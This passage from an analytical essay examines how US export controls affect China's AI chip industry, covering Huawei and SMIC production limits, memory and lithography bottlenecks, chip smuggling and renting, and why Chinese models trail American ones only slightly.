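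Hayakawa and Yang compare companies, which gives better evidence than the timing of national programmes. Companies whose licence applications faced a presumption of denial received more government subsidies after being added to the list, while those under the milder case-by-case policy did not and stockpiled parts instead. Together with the earlier plans, this suggests that China would have subsidised its chip industry heavily even without American controls, and that the controls affected which companies got the money.

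### What Chinese chipmakers can produce in 2026

Chinese AI chips are taking over their home market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies should gain a much larger share of China's AI server market. Analysts cited in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (Tom's Hardware) expect Chinese suppliers together to eventually reach a 90% share.

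Market share is a poor measure of a domestic chipmaker's progress when its main competitor has left the market. If Nvidia sells 60 chips in China and Huawei sells 40, and Nvidia then stops, Huawei has the whole market without making any more chips. China's own rules also keep Nvidia out of state-funded data centres, so domestic chipmakers would still have some protection from competition if the United States lifted its controls.

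In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The 910C has about four-fifths of the processing performance of Nvidia's H200 and about a third of the newer B200's.

By a rough estimate, Nvidia sells far more computing power than Huawei. Its data-centre revenue was more than $100 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Even if half of that paid for networking equipment and each chip cost $50,000, Nvidia would have sold a million chips in three months. If those were as fast as a B200, they had nearly five times the processing performance of all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in the year.

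Huawei is improving quickly. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the company has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) predicts that the 960 will go on sale in 2027 but still trail Nvidia's best chips. Huawei makes up for weaker chips partly by connecting more of them, which increases its need for both chips and electricity.

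The shortage comes mostly from manufacturing. SMIC makes Huawei's processors on older immersion lithography machines, and the repeated printing this requires takes longer and spoils more chips. SMIC reached 7 nanometres this way by 2023. In December 2025 TechInsights found an improved version of that process in a Huawei phone chip, but judged it less advanced than the 5-nanometre processes that TSMC and Samsung introduced in 2020. Part of Huawei's supply came from outside China. CSIS estimated in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei AI chips through other companies' orders.

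SMIC has done far better commercially than the average company on the Entity List. Its revenue was $3.9 billion in 2020, the year it was added to the list. TrendForce's figures imply revenue of about $2.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, nearly three times the 2020 rate. Much of that comes from older types of chip, which the controls mostly do not restrict. TSMC's revenue grew slightly faster over the same period, so SMIC has grown with the market but has not gained on TSMC.

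Memory may hold Huawei back even more than processors do. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were making HBM2, an early generation of high-bandwidth memory, and planned to ship HBM3 by 2026. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in 2022, so even if the plan succeeds, Chinese suppliers will be about four years behind. Chinese companies stockpiled Korean memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, but those stocks will run out.

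In 2023 Chinese equipment makers supplied 3.2% of the world's chipmaking machines by value and 9.6% of those bought in China, according to CSIS, although the research firm Bernstein put their share in China at 15%. Nearly all their machines were for making older types of chip. Their share has risen since, helped by China's rules on buying domestic machines.

ASML's lithography machines are the hardest to replace. American Affairs describes a network of roughly two thousand companies around Huawei, plus about thirty organisations working on advanced lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

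American export controls therefore both help and hinder Huawei. The limits on Nvidia's sales leave Huawei with customers it could not otherwise have won, but the limits on chipmaking machines and memory stop it from supplying them all. If the limits on machines and memory weakened while those on Nvidia's sales remained, Huawei could meet demand in a market protected from Nvidia's competition, which is the outcome critics of the controls fear most.

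### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese AI developers use smuggled chips as well as those that Huawei can make and Nvidia can legally ship. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is mostly court cases, online advertisements and reports from traders. In December 2025 American prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, some of them relabelled with the name of a fake company.

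SemiAnalysis's estimate of at least $11 billion of diverted servers in 2026 would imply a larger trade. If each server held eight H200s and cost $300,000, the servers would contain about 290,000 chips. The true number could be much lower, because some of the servers may have held no AI chips and newer models cost more.

Renting chips abroad was simpler and, until the rule of November 2026, generally legal. Chinese developers seem to have used this option heavily, given how much cloud business companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule.

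Smuggling and renting chips gives Chinese AI developers more computing power but takes customers away from Huawei, which reduces both the harm the controls do to the developers and the protection they give Huawei. Stricter enforcement would probably hurt the developers much more than it helped Huawei, because Huawei already cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

### Why a small gap between models does not show that controls failed

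Chinese AI models are close behind American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best models American companies offer to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between downloadable and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Both figures leave out any stronger models that companies keep for internal use.

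The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that controls have bought time but created a Chinese AI industry "totally independent of Western influence". The claim of independence goes too far, because DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800s and other Chinese developers have used smuggled or rented American chips. Their models partly reflect what they can do with American hardware, so the models cannot show that China no longer needs it.

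A large shortage of computing power can also show up as only a short delay, because AI gets cheaper so quickly. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. At that pace, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computing budget could afford the same performance about nine months later. The estimate covers only the cost of running models, and training costs may fall at a different rate.

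It is also easier for a developer to follow its rivals than to lead them, because it can read their published research, avoid their failed experiments, and train a new model partly on the answers of an existing one, a method called distillation. Chinese developers have worked hard to reduce the computing power they need, and Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted towards methods for doing this after October 2022.

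Jin and colleagues also looked at how often developers copied open language-model projects to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, the number of copies rose by 0.143 per project per week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. They treat this as an association, since other events, such as the release of popular Chinese models, could have caused the rise.

Benchmarks measure how good a model is, but not how many people can use it or how many experiments its developer can run. A company might have enough chips to train an excellent model but too few to serve it to a hundred million customers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had an interest in explaining why DeepSeek was behind, but his account is consistent with Chinese companies' efforts to get American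 chips by other routes.

Judging the controls fairly requires knowing how large the gap between Chinese and American developers would be without them. Chinese developers might have been level by now, or ahead. Liu and colleagues could compare companies, but researchers have no country similar to China that faced no restrictions to compare it with.

The small gap between Chinese and American models is evidence against the more ambitious claim that controls would keep Chinese AI years behind. Discussing a Huawei phone chip in April 2024, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said that Chinese technology was "years behind what we have in the United States" and that the controls were working. Chinese chips still seem to be years behind, but Chinese models are not. It would be much stronger evidence that the controls had failed if a Chinese developer trained a leading model entirely on Chinese-made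 chips and could then offer it to as many users as its American rivals.
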